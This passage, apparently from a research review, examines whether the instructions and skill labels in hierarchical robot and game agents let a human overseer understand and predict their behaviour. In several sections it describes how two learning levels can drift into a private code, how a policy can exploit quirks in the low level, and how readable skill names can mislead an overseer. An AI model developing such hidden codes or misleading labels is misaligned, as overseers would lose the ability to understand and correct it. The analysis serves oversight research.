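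The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 orders, two thirds of them unique. Some were complicated, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" or "If attacked retreat south". The team trained one model to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors, without using any reward.

The two-level agent won 58% and lost 31% of its games against a model that imitated the players' actions directly. When the executor model treated each instruction as an arbitrary code, the win rate was 50%. A version that read the words but ignored their order won 54%. Word order matters because "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" contain the same words.

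The instructor model still chose from a list of at most the 500 most common orders, about 1% of the different orders people had written. The win rate rose from 48% with a list of 50 orders to 58% with 500. This presents a trade-off for an overseer, who could read through 500 orders before the game starts but not every sentence a model might write.

The agent also had faults that would mislead someone who read only the orders. The executor sometimes acted without an order, partly because some human players had done so. The instructor sometimes gave impossible orders, such as attacking with a unit it did not have. The executor took the last five orders into account, because an order such as "keep scouting" stays in force after the next one arrives. Its win rate fell to 53% when it could see only the latest order. An overseer would therefore need to see several recent orders to understand what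 the units were doing.

### Setters and solvers

Ahuja and colleagues let the high-level policy write its own sentences instead of choosing from the list. Their agent moves through a simulated 3D world to reach a golden apple behind one of two gates. A gate opens when the agent places an object of the right colour on its sensor. The objects and the gates are on different levels, so the agent cannot try every object in turn.

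The two easy tasks have only one object to pick up, and it is always in front of the agent at the start. The two hard tasks have several objects, and the colours of the sensors change every episode, so the agent has to go and look at the sensors before it can choose.

The training data came from pairs of people. A "Setter" watched the screen and typed instructions into a chat window, and a "Solver" carried them out. The low-level policy learned to imitate the Solvers by predicting their next motor command from the images so far and the current instruction. The team then froze this policy so that later training could not change it.

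The high-level policy writes a sentence every eight time steps, and the low-level policy follows it until the next one arrives. Training adjusts the high-level policy to reduce two losses, which are numbers that measure how badly it is doing. The first is the imitation loss:

L_BC = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ ln π(gₜ | o≤ₜ)

Here gₜ is the Setter's instruction at time t, o≤ₜ is the images up to that time, and π(gₜ | o≤ₜ) is the probability that the policy would write the same instruction. The sums run over the B recordings in a training batch and the time steps in each recording. A step adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives the Setter's instruction a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. The policy therefore reduces this loss by writing what a person would have written in the same situation.

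The second is the reward loss, for which the agent plays the tasks itself:

L_RL = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ (Rₜ − Vₜ) ln π(gₜ | o≤ₜ)

Now gₜ is the agent's own sentence, Rₜ is the return it then earned, and Vₜ is the return it had expected. (The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign and the brackets, but the method needs both.) Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.4, writes "pick up the blue block" and earns 1. The difference is +0.6, so training makes that sentence more likely in that situation. If the agent earns nothing, the difference is −0.4 and the sentence becomes less likely.

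The total loss is a weighted sum of the two:

L = w_BC L_BC + w_RL L_RL

With only the imitation loss or only the reward loss, the agent learned none of the four tasks in the training time available. When one weight was a thousand times larger than the other, it did reasonably well on the easy tasks but not on the hard ones. It did best when the weights were comparable. This is probably because imitation leads the agent to sensible sentences, which it would almost never find by chance, and it then learns from reward which of them work.

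A flat agent with the same data learned only the easy tasks. Training it to also predict the Setters' instructions did not help it with the hard ones. Both agents had learned from the sentences, so the hierarchical agent's advantage seems to have come from acting through them.

The researchers also recorded 80 episodes and counted the agent's instructions. The hard tasks needed many more instructions than the easy ones, and a wider variety. "Drop it" was much more common in the hard tasks, where the low-level policy could pick up the wrong object. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the high-level policy had learned to correct these mistakes. "Move back" and "Move forward" were also more common, possibly because the agent was looking around for the right key.

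An overseer could use such a log to find where an agent has trouble, even though nobody designed "Drop it" as a warning. But the analysis left out every instruction that appeared fewer than 100 times, so it could not show whether the agent sometimes wrote strange sentences. It also did not test whether people who read the instructions could predict what the agent would do.

### Why freeze the low level?

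Suppose both levels of the mug robot kept learning from the reward for delivering the mug. The high level might start sending "open the cupboard" to make the robot grasp the mug, and the low level might learn to respond by grasping it. The robot would earn the same reward, so the reward would not discourage this change, which is called semantic drift. Freezing the low level prevents its part of the drift. It learned from people what "open the cupboard" means, and it keeps responding the same way however the high level uses the phrase. Ahuja and colleagues say that the two levels therefore cannot develop a private code through reinforcement learning.

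Even with the low level frozen, a high-level policy trained without the imitation loss could exploit a quirk in how the low level responds to an instruction. If "move back" happened to make the robot turn towards the sensors, the policy might use it for that purpose. The imitation loss discourages this by favouring sentences that a person would have written at that moment, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

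Freezing the low-level policy also preserves its mistakes. If it confuses mugs with glasses when its training ends, it will go on confusing them. It cannot learn a better grip from experience either, so the high-level policy has to work around its weaknesses. "Drop it" may be an example. The agent learned to put down the wrong object after the low-level policy had picked it up, but that policy did not improve. Jiang and colleagues also trained the two levels separately, and suggested adjusting them together in future work.

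How much this matters depends on how good the low-level policy is. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) tested this on real robots by having a human expert write the commands in place of the high-level policy. The low-level policy then carried out its tasks almost without error, which suggests that most failures came from the choice of command. However, the expert chose commands that seemed likely to work, and someone who didn't know the robot might have phrased them differently.

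More training can also make a low-level policy worse at following instructions. In the Google DeepMind study *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) trained Black and colleagues' π0.5 further on a single instruction. The model became less responsive to other instructions, and the success rate of the whole two-level system fell from 73% to 32%. This training was deliberately narrow, but the result shows that developers who want to keep improving a low-level policy have to protect its understanding of language.

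One way to keep the channel in ordinary language is to train both levels on human descriptions. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a robot system whose two levels learn separately from the same human-written instructions. The high level learns to write such instructions, and the low level learns to carry them out. Both can improve without inventing a new vocabulary, but the robot's movements may still fail to match the words.

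### Robots that write their own subtasks

In many recent robots, the high-level policy is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. It sends short instructions to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues point out that this design closely resembles the options framework. The instruction selects the option, the vision-language-action model is the option's policy, and a separate rule determines when to request the next instruction.

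The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that developers currently favour text because it works well with existing vision-language models. It describes text as flexible but sometimes ambiguous, computer code as precise but brittle, and images of the goal as detailed but demanding to generate. Since developers did not choose text mainly for oversight, overseers get a readable channel as a by-product and could lose it if another format worked better.

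In Shi and colleagues' system, a person can ask for a vegetarian sandwich without pickles, and the high-level policy turns the request into commands such as "pick up one slice of bread". To train it, the team cut recordings of human-controlled robots into skills of one to three seconds and labelled them. Another model then generated requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for "pick up KitKat".

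Shi and colleagues compared their system with one that used GPT-4o as the high-level policy and with a flat robot. A human judge, who did not know which system was running, decided whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Their system scored more than 40% higher than GPT-4o on average. GPT-4o sometimes lost track of the scene and once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". The flat robot gave no commands to read, so the judge had to guess its intentions from its movements, as an overseer would.

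Later systems differ in how much they put into the text. In *HiVLA* (2026), a robot's subtasks usually combine one basic skill, such as "pick", with one object. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the high-level policy also keeps a memory of the task and can use extra computation for difficult choices. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains the low level to accept several kinds of command. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines text with images and settings for speed and quality.

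| System | What the text contains | When the high level updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A short command, sometimes with a spoken reply to the user | Every second, or when the user speaks |
| Black and colleagues | A subtask, such as "rearrange the pillow" | Each time the model plans its next movements |
| *HiVLA* | Usually one basic skill and one object | At each decision step |
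| *τ0-VLA* | A subtask that takes the robot's memory of the task into account | Each time the model plans its next movements |
| Ai and colleagues | The overall task, a subtask, and settings for speed and quality | When the next subtask begins |
| Hu, Shridhar and colleagues | A short instruction | Every 8 seconds in the standard set-up |

Ai and colleagues added images because text leaves out details that the robot needs. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. A separate model generates images of what the robot's cameras should see in the near future, and updates them whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. These images helped with unusual requests, such as picking up "the fruit on the largest plate". They could also help an overseer, for example by showing which of six mugs the robot is about to take. But an overseer who reads only the text will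 miss part of what guides the robot.

People can also give the robot subtasks themselves. Ai and colleagues' robot had no recordings of robots loading an air fryer, so a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". The team then trained the high-level policy on these instructions. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well on its own as it had with live coaching, and nobody had to record any new movements. The robot often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, and in 60–80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

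### How much the text layer helps, and how fast it changes

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues measured the effect of the high-level policy by giving three systems the same low-level policy. The flat system passed the user's request straight to the low-level policy. The basic hierarchy added a vision-language model with simple settings, and the best hierarchy used the settings that had performed best in earlier experiments. In simulation, they ran 1,000 trials of each kind of task. The real robot had to put fruit on plates of the same colour.

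| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks that need reasoning | Fruits placed by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Basic hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The basic hierarchy made no difference on short tasks, which resemble the low-level policy's training recordings. It helped when the robot had to combine several skills or work out what the user meant. The best hierarchy's simulated results are somewhat inflated, because it received data from the simulator on which objects were touching. The real robot had only its cameras and still did much better than the flat system, although 15 fruits is a small sample.

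The high-level policy did better when a model first described the scene in words, including where each object was, than when it had only the images. If the robot displayed this description, an overseer could also catch a mistake, such as a glass identified as a mug, before the high-level policy wrote any instruction.

The researchers also compared three rules for when to move on to the next instruction. A success detector, a model that checks whether the robot has finished the current instruction, worked best. A fixed timer came second, and having the high-level policy estimate in advance how long each instruction would take came last. As with the mug robot's time limit, the choice matters to an overseer because a new instruction is evidence that the robot completed the last one only if a reliable success detector triggered it.

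Hu, Shridhar and colleagues recommend setting timers to 4 to 8 seconds, because shorter intervals use more computation and improve performance only slightly. Intervals of that length would also suit an overseer better than the one-second updates in Shi and colleagues' system. The skills in that system's training data last three seconds at most, about as long as drivers took on average to take back control, so the robot would often finish a command such as "pick up the pickles" before a person could read it and react.

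## Do skills that agents discover for themselves mean anything to a person?

In the systems described so far, people supplied the words for the skills, either as a list or as examples of ordinary speech. Other researchers let agents discover skills from reward, from the variety of their own behaviour or from recordings. Such an agent might learn to use the serving hatch without anyone suggesting it. But it represents each skill as an index, a row of numbers or a pattern of activity in a neural network, and someone has to work out afterwards what the skill means, if anything.

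### Options learned from reward

The best-known method for learning options from reward is option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The designer chooses only the number of options. Training then adjusts the options' policies, their termination conditions and the high-level policy together to increase the return. The high-level policy outputs an index, such as "option 3". Every option may start in any state, so an overseer can't infer anything about the situation from seeing option 3 begin.

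Training moves the parameters ϑ of the termination condition β(s′, o) in the direction

−Σ w(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

The sum runs over state-option pairs, and the weight w is larger for pairs that the agent meets often and early. Q is the return the agent expects if it continues with the option, and V is the return it expects if it chooses again. Suppose the mug robot is heading to the kitchen and expects a return of 0.70 from continuing and 0.75 from choosing again. The advantage A = Q − V is −0.05, and because of the minus sign in front of the sum, training makes the option more likely to end there.

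This rule tends to produce option collapse. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that if a fresh choice takes the best available option, the current option is among the candidates, so V can never be lower than Q and A can never be positive. Training can therefore raise but not lower the probability that an option ends. Bacon and his co-authors had already noticed that options shrink and gave a more general reason. Primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so the return contains no incentive to keep options long.

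*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes both forms of collapse, in which options last only a single step or one option takes over. An overseer would see a new option index at every time step in the first case and an index that never changes in the second.

Option-critic sometimes produced options that a person could describe. In the four-room grid, options were most likely to end near the doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had ended their hand-made options. In the game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the "up" button and the other for sequences that included "down". This solution is easy to interpret, as Bacon and colleagues say, but the names describe only the buttons pressed. A submarine may go up to get air, to reach a diver or to line up with a shark, and NEXUS had a separate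 skill for each of those purposes.

### Charging the agent for switching

If the return gives no reason to keep options long, a designer can add one. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) penalize the agent by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches options, which they justify by the computing time a new decision takes. In the termination rule, A becomes A + η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* describes this η as a margin, meaning that a new option replaces the current one only if it is better by at least η. With η = 0.02, the mug robot's −0.05 becomes −0.03 and the option still tends to end. With η = 0.10, it becomes +0.05 and the option tends to continue.

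Longer options reduce the average penalty per step. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. An option that always ends after one step incurs the full η at each step. With κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the average falls to about 0.11η.

The team tested this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost of switching, the options soon ended at every step. With it, the agent kept one option for long stretches and ended it mostly at intersections, where it had to pick a direction. In a version that counts only the immediate cost of a switch, scores also rose at η = 0.02, from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in the game Hero. The right value of η is hard to find because its effect depends on the size of a game's rewards. With a different version of the cost, the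 Hero agent scored zero at one setting.

Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to understand because they compress information, and they judged their own options to be intuitive from coloured maps of the agent's route. The maps show when the agent makes a decision, but they don't give an overseer a name for the option it chose. A deliberation cost also doesn't reward options for having a purpose a person would recognise, and if it is high enough, the agent's best solution is a single option that never ends.

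### Skills or spare copies?

Agents with more options tend to learn faster in the four-room grid, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the options are useful skills. Liu and Jing tested that interpretation on the original algorithm. They trained 350 agents for each condition, froze them, switched off random exploration inside the options and calculated the exact number of steps each agent would need to reach the goal, capped at 1,000.

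The first test forced every option to end after a single step, which removes anything that could count as a skill. This made almost no difference. With one option, the ordinary agent needed 962.5 steps on average and the agent with forced endings needed 963.2. With eight options, they needed 117.4 and 122.5. Both agents improved about eightfold, so the improvement could not have come from behaviour that lasts more than one step.

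A proof explains part of this result. If the termination test and the high-level policy use the same value estimates, the learned rule ends the option at every step, as the forced version does. If the high-level policy explores but the test does not, the test can block the exploration. In the worst case, the agent's total loss relative to the best policy then grows linearly with time, whereas it grows only logarithmically for an agent that always ends its options. During training, the learned rule reduced the number of steps by 12–24% with two options and increased it by 11–37% with eight, so it doesn't consistently help or hurt.

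The problem was in the options' own policies. At the original settings, the algorithm multiplies each advantage by 250 before it updates an option's policy. If four actions start out equally likely, a single advantage of 0.032 raises the probability of one of them to about 99.9%. The option then almost never takes the other actions in that state, so a wrong choice is unlikely to be corrected. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis". In a typical option, about three fifths of the states were stuck on an action that no optimal policy would take.

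Adding options did not fix the individual options. In a version of the grid with random jumps, the average option was stuck in 59.0% of states when there was one option and 59.4% when there were eight. But the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% to 4%, because the options got stuck in different states.

When the researchers instead made the agent act randomly 10% of the time in the second half of training, agents with a single option improved from 306.7 steps to 55.4, and all 350 agents got better. Under a reward that penalized every step, agents trained with this exploration were slower the more options they had, going from 36.5 steps with one option to 85.0 with eight.

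An option can therefore have a stable index and seem to an overseer to have a sensible role without being a skill. Someone who watches option 3 take the robot through the kitchen doorway may call it "leave the kitchen". But the high-level policy may have chosen option 3 only because it works in that spot, and a few steps away it might push against a wall. Even the high-level policy's choice of an option is weak evidence that the option suits the situation. With eight options, the policy picked a stuck option in 43% of states although a working one was available.

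The evidence comes from small rooms, and the test for stuck states works only in environments where researchers can calculate the best actions. A neural-network version in continuous rooms showed the same benefit from exploration. One option that had needed more than 960 steps during training needed 299 or 250, depending on how the agent moved. Liu and Jing's proofs apply to termination rules that agents learn from return alone. It is still unknown whether adding a deliberation cost avoids the problem, so the result doesn't show that the long options in Amidar were useless.

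### Subgoals as directions, coordinates and pictures

In goal-conditioned agents, the manager's goal has meaning because the worker is rewarded for carrying it out. Vezhnevets and colleagues, who built FeUdal Networks on this principle, warn that training the whole system as one network on the task reward would have turned the manager's goals into internal signals with no meaning of their own.

Their manager issues a direction in a learned space of states. The worker's extra reward at time t is

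(1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), with i running from 1 to c

where s is the manager's internal description of the situation, g is a goal direction and c is 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the agent has moved in exactly the requested direction, 0 if its movement was unrelated and −1 if it went the opposite way. The same direction can be useful in many places. The paper's examples are evading an enemy and swimming up for air.

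A person can't interpret such a direction directly, because the network learned the axes of the space. To interpret the goals in Montezuma's Revenge, the team searched the rest of the game for the frame that best matched each one. The most frequent matches were recognisable waypoints in the first room. This is a reasonable way to study a finished game, but it relies on future frames, so it would not help an overseer who has to decide during play.

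The manager also issues a goal at every time step, and the worker follows a blend of the most recent ones. An overseer would see gradual drift, with no point where one skill ends and another begins. The team also held a randomly chosen goal fixed in Seaquest and mapped where the submarine went, which would be a more practical method for an overseer.

HIRO's target poses are easier to interpret in principle, but only because Nachum and colleagues chose meaningful coordinates for them. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that HIRO did poorly when the agent had only raw sensor readings similar to a laser scanner's, and that knowing the agent's true location was critical to HIRO's success. A home robot that relies on cameras may have no ready-made set of such coordinates.

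*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by turning learned goals into pictures. Its agent, Director, trains a world model, a network that compresses camera images into 1,024 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A second network compresses them into eight symbols with eight possible values each, giving nearly 17 million combinations. Every eight time steps, the manager picks a combination. Director expands it into 1,024 numbers that serve as the worker's target, and the world model can draw this target as an image.

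In a maze with coloured walls, the images showed a simulated four-legged robot's plan clearly. The manager first set the purple wall in the middle as the goal, then the reward object, and then the brown wall behind it, so that the robot would step onto the object. In Crafter, the images showed an inventory with more wood and a pickaxe, and a cave to hide in as night fell. Director reached the goal in all four mazes without a designer's list of coordinates or subtasks, whereas a flat agent with the same kind of world model reached it only in the smallest.

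Of the three kinds of subgoal, these pictures would be the most useful to an overseer, but they have several drawbacks:

- **They leave things out.** In a walking task, the image showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The underlying numbers can also specify a speed, which a still image can't show.
- **They put too much in.** Director's goals describe a complete state, with no way to mark which parts matter. If the mug robot's picture showed a mug on the table and the lamp switched on, the overseer could not tell whether the robot intended to touch the lamp.
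- **They may show a side effect.** In one maze game, the agent jumps to a random place after it collects the reward object. The manager learned to ask for the animation that accompanies the jump.
- **They change quickly.** The maze robot receives 50 commands a second, so the manager sets a goal about six times a second. An overseer can follow the images only when successive goals are alike.

The log can also become less detailed as the agent improves. In the maze, Director's manager set fewer intermediate goals later in training, when the worker could reach distant goals by itself.

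Director's standard worker earns reward only for reaching goals. When Hafner and colleagues also gave it the task reward, its performance rose to match that of a leading flat agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues likewise let their worker keep the task reward. But a worker that receives task reward has an incentive to depart from a goal when doing so earns more reward, so an overseer has less reason to trust the goal as a guide to what the agent will do. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the images to audit failures afterwards and, in some situations, to intervene.

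### Skills that are different from each other

An agent can also learn skills before it has a task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduces DIAYN, a method that rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill index z at random and follows that skill until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill is running from the states the agent visits.

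The objective is

F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

The mutual information I(S; Z) measures how much the state S reveals about the skill Z. The entropy H[A | S] measures how random the actions are. The last term subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the skill beyond what the state does, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. The paper's example is the force with which a robot arm grips a cup that does not move. After some rearranging, the objective becomes

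F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

so the method should use all the skills equally often, make each one easy to recognise from the state, and let each one act as randomly as possible. In practice, the agent's reward in state s is

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, p is 0.1. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right answer, the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. If it can only guess, the reward is 0.

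This reward does not refer to a purpose. One skill could hold the mug robot's arm slightly to the left and another slightly to the right, and both could earn close to the maximum. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. Their remedy is the term for random actions, since skills that move about randomly have to keep further apart to remain recognisable. But that distance is measured in the numbers that describe the state. They prove that, on a simple grid, the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills. An even division of a kitchen's states could still put the open cupboard and the closed one in the same skill.

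Skills that agents discover can be easy to recognise without including the ones an overseer needs. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over, and people who watch the videos can name these movements at once. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line. An overseer could name every curve and still have no skill for going to a door.

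Later work found more weaknesses in the objective. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that rewards based on mutual information are higher for known states than for new ones, so agents leave much of the environment unvisited. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example of two sets of skills that score equally although one explores better. If the score can't distinguish those two sets, there is little reason to expect it to identify the set that a person would find meaningful.

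DIAYN avoids one form of collapse, in which the agent soon practises only a handful of skills. This happened in an earlier method that learned how often to use each skill and came to favour those that were already diverse. DIAYN keeps the probability of choosing each skill fixed, so every skill gets practice. An overseer then has a full list of different behaviours to watch and name, though some are useless.

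### Skills inside a model's activations

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for skills in a model trained only to predict an agent's next action and observation. Its training recordings showed agents visiting coloured squares in a set order. The agents either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for which square an agent was heading to.

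The researchers first checked whether the grid model had worked out the subgoals anyway. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations (the numbers it passes from one layer to the next) and calculate a probability for each subgoal:

p(g | e) = softmax(U e)

Here e is the list of activations, U is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the model, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. The probes became more confident as an episode went on and the agent's movements revealed where it was going.

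A probe could give an overseer a readable subgoal, but only from a list someone has already written. The researchers could train their probe because they had designed the tasks and knew the right answers.

Next, they tested whether changing the activations would change the behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a controller that adds a correction to the activations in the middle of the model. By switching these controllers on in the right order, they could make the model complete longer sequences than it had seen in training.

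They then removed the labels. A new network, the metacontroller, had to invent the controllers and decide when to change them. It describes each controller by a code z of eight numbers, and a switching unit β determines how the code changes over time:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

where z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code. If β is 0, the old code stays in force, and if β is 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller learned by improving the model's predictions of recorded actions, with a penalty on how much information its codes could carry. During this training, it could look ahead to the rest of the recording. Nobody told it to switch rarely, yet β settled close to 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the agent changed subgoals. The match with the true subgoals was nearly perfect.

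It worked only because the researchers had frozen the original model. When they trained both networks together, the system usually switched codes once, at the beginning, and then kept the same one, which is the single-option form of collapse. Freezing preserved a structure the model had already learned from the recordings, whereas Ahuja and colleagues froze their low-level policy to preserve the meaning of words.

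The researchers call the last step internal reinforcement learning, and it treats the frozen model as part of the environment. A new high-level policy reads the model's activations and outputs a code, which stays active until the switching unit fires. The policy earns a reward only if the agent completes the whole sequence. Randomly sampling primitive actions from the original model would succeed about once in a million attempts. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate, while standard reinforcement learning and the other methods the researchers tried failed to learn within a million episodes.

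The codes have no names because training doesn't require them. A code is useful if it helps predict or produce the right actions, and eight unlabelled numbers do that as well as a phrase would. To find out what the codes meant, the researchers let the ant move with random codes, noted which coloured square it reached, and saved the code active at the time. If the ant reached the blue square, they called the code "go to blue".

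They then used the saved codes in new layouts, partway through an episode. The ant reached the intended square in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the code. For a pair of squares that never followed each other in training, the code raised success from 10% to 24%. Kobayashi and colleagues consider this significant because the codes came from noisy random samples in other layouts. These results show that the codes influence where the ant goes, but an overseer who saw "go to blue" on a display and expected the ant to get there would have been wrong in nearly two thirds of these tests.

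### Finding skills in recordings

LOKI, a system described in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tries to recover skills that match human ideas of a task. Its data were 71 successful recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Each recording shows one of three tasks, made up of four jobs such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on the light and opening a hinged cabinet. The system receives a label for the task but no information about where one job ends and the next begins.

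It finds the boundaries in three steps:

1. A network learns a code for each task and measures how clearly each moment belongs to one of them. Moving the kettle occurs in only one task, so the answer is clear. Opening the microwave occurs in all three, so the answer is uncertain. A sudden change in uncertainty marks a boundary.
2. A second network learns to reconstruct short stretches of movement. A jump in its error suggests a further boundary, which the system removes if the movements on both sides fall into the same cluster.
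3. The system finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every recording of that task fit it.

The robot then learns to carry out each numbered skill and to recognise when the skill should end. Its high level runs through the fixed sequence of skills for the task and doesn't make decisions.

Zhu and colleagues call the skills interpretable because their boundaries line up well with the known tasks and because similar movements lie close together in a plot of the system's internal codes. Opening the microwave and opening the hinged cabinet, for example, both involve a rotating arm movement. The learned termination test was right to within four time steps 93.7% of the time.

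This is closer to what an overseer needs than most of the earlier results, since the units are jobs that a person would recognise. But the benchmark supplied the words "microwave" and "kettle", and LOKI itself produces numbers. The third step may also make the record tidier than the behaviour was, because a recording in which the arm did something unusual ends up with the same sequence as the others. The first step depends on which tasks are in the collection. If a second task involved the kettle, moving it would become a shared skill instead of a task-specific one, although the arm's movements would be the same.

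The skills also made the robot's actions less accurate. Zhu and colleagues compared methods by how well each predicted the next step in unseen recordings. A flat policy that knew only the task label had an average error of 2.09, compared with 6.94 for the better version of LOKI and 10.6 and 12.9 for two other skill-discovery methods. Zhu and colleagues also say that LOKI achieves high success rates, but this comparison doesn't measure success rates.

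### Who decides that a skill is interpretable?

Researchers have used the word "interpretable" for quite different findings:

| System | What the high level issues | Can a person read it directly? | What the researchers took as a sign of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon and colleagues | An index | No | Options end near doorways or favour one button |
| Harb and colleagues | An index | No | Options end at intersections |
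| Vezhnevets and colleagues | A direction in a learned space | No | The best-matching later frames are waypoints |
| Hafner and colleagues | A code that becomes an image | Partly | The images show places and objects that the task needs |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | An index | No | Videos show recognisable movements |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Eight numbers | No | Switches match known subgoals, and reused codes steer the ant |
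| Zhu and colleagues | A number in a fixed sequence | No | Boundaries and clusters match known jobs |

In the first five rows, the researchers described what they saw their own agents do. They knew the tasks and could choose which examples to show. The studies in the last two rows use a stricter test, because a result can fail to match the known subgoals. But that test requires knowing the correct subgoals, and researchers usually turn to skill discovery because nobody knows them. None of these studies asked people outside the team to name a skill or predict what the agent would do next.

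Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment with saved codes suggests a way to name skills when there is no correct answer to check against. The mug robot's developers could run a discovered skill from many starting points, agree on a name such as "open the cupboard", then start the skill in new kitchens and count how often the cupboard ends up open. If the count is low, they can split the skill, retrain it or leave it unnamed. This would be manageable for a few dozen skills but not for Director's 17 million codes. If developers already know which skills an overseer needs to see, it is more direct to give each one its own reward, as NEXUS does.

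## Does a skill's name tell the truth about what the agent does?

Skills that people named in advance need the same kind of test as discovered ones, because a clear name can be wrong, and even an accurate one can leave out what the overseer most needs to know.

### Four ways a readable name can mislead

| Failure | What the overseer reads | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished skill | "Grasp the mug" | The robot's fingers close on air, or on the sugar bowl, and the words stay on the display |
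| Bad route | "Open the cupboard" | The door ends up open, but the robot has knocked over a glass |
| Private code | "Open the cupboard" | The robot grasps the mug, because its two levels trained together and now use those words for that job |
| Missing reason | "Grasp the blue mug" | The robot takes the blue mug because it is nearest, while the overseer assumes it chose the clean one |

A skill's name is false if the agent doesn't finish the skill, or if semantic drift has turned the name into a private code. The private code is harder to notice because the robot may still deliver the mug on time. If the robot breaks a glass by taking a bad route, the name is true but omits the damage. The name can also omit the reason for a choice, such as taking a mug because it is nearest. That omission does no harm until the situation changes. If the nearest mug is dirty tomorrow, the robot will still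 take it, and an overseer who didn't know the reason will have predicted the wrong choice.

### A measure of faithful names

For each name, developers can write down which end states it describes. "Open the cupboard" describes every state in which the door stands open. They can then estimate two probabilities:

F = P(the skill ends in a state that its name describes)

U = P(the skill causes at least one unwanted effect on the way)

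Suppose they run "open the cupboard" 200 times, with these invented results:

| | No unwanted effect | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Door open at the end | 176 | 14 |
| Door not open | 8 | 2 |

F is 190/200, or 95%, and U is 16/200, or 8%. The skill does its job without any unwanted effect in 176 runs, or 88%. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026), a test of whether robots damage the objects they handle, reports a similar measure, the "safe success rate". It also reports the share of successes that leave the object undamaged, which here would be 176/190, or 93%. This share separates how careful a robot is from how often it succeeds. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) likewise aims for a high probability that a robot completes its task and stays safe throughout.

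Someone has to decide which contacts count as unwanted, because counting every contact would make a careful robot look dangerous. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup, or push one object aside to reach another.

Small error rates add up over a task. If each of the mug robot's five skills is faithful 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all five names are faithful in about 77% of runs (0.95⁵). With thirty skills at 99% each, all the names are faithful in about 74% of runs (0.99³⁰). For all thirty to be faithful in 95% of runs, each skill would have to be faithful about 99.8% of the time.

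Real failures are rarely independent, since a dark kitchen might affect every skill at once. The record would be faithful in 95% of runs if all five skills failed in the same runs, and in 75% if no two ever failed in the same run. To be 95% confident that a skill is faithful at least 99% of the time, developers need about 300 runs without a failure, in kitchens like the ones where the robot will work.

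F can reveal an unfinished skill or a private code, and U can reveal a bad route. Because both measure only what happens after the agent chooses a skill, they can't detect when the skill's name leaves out the reason for that choice.

### How two levels develop a private code

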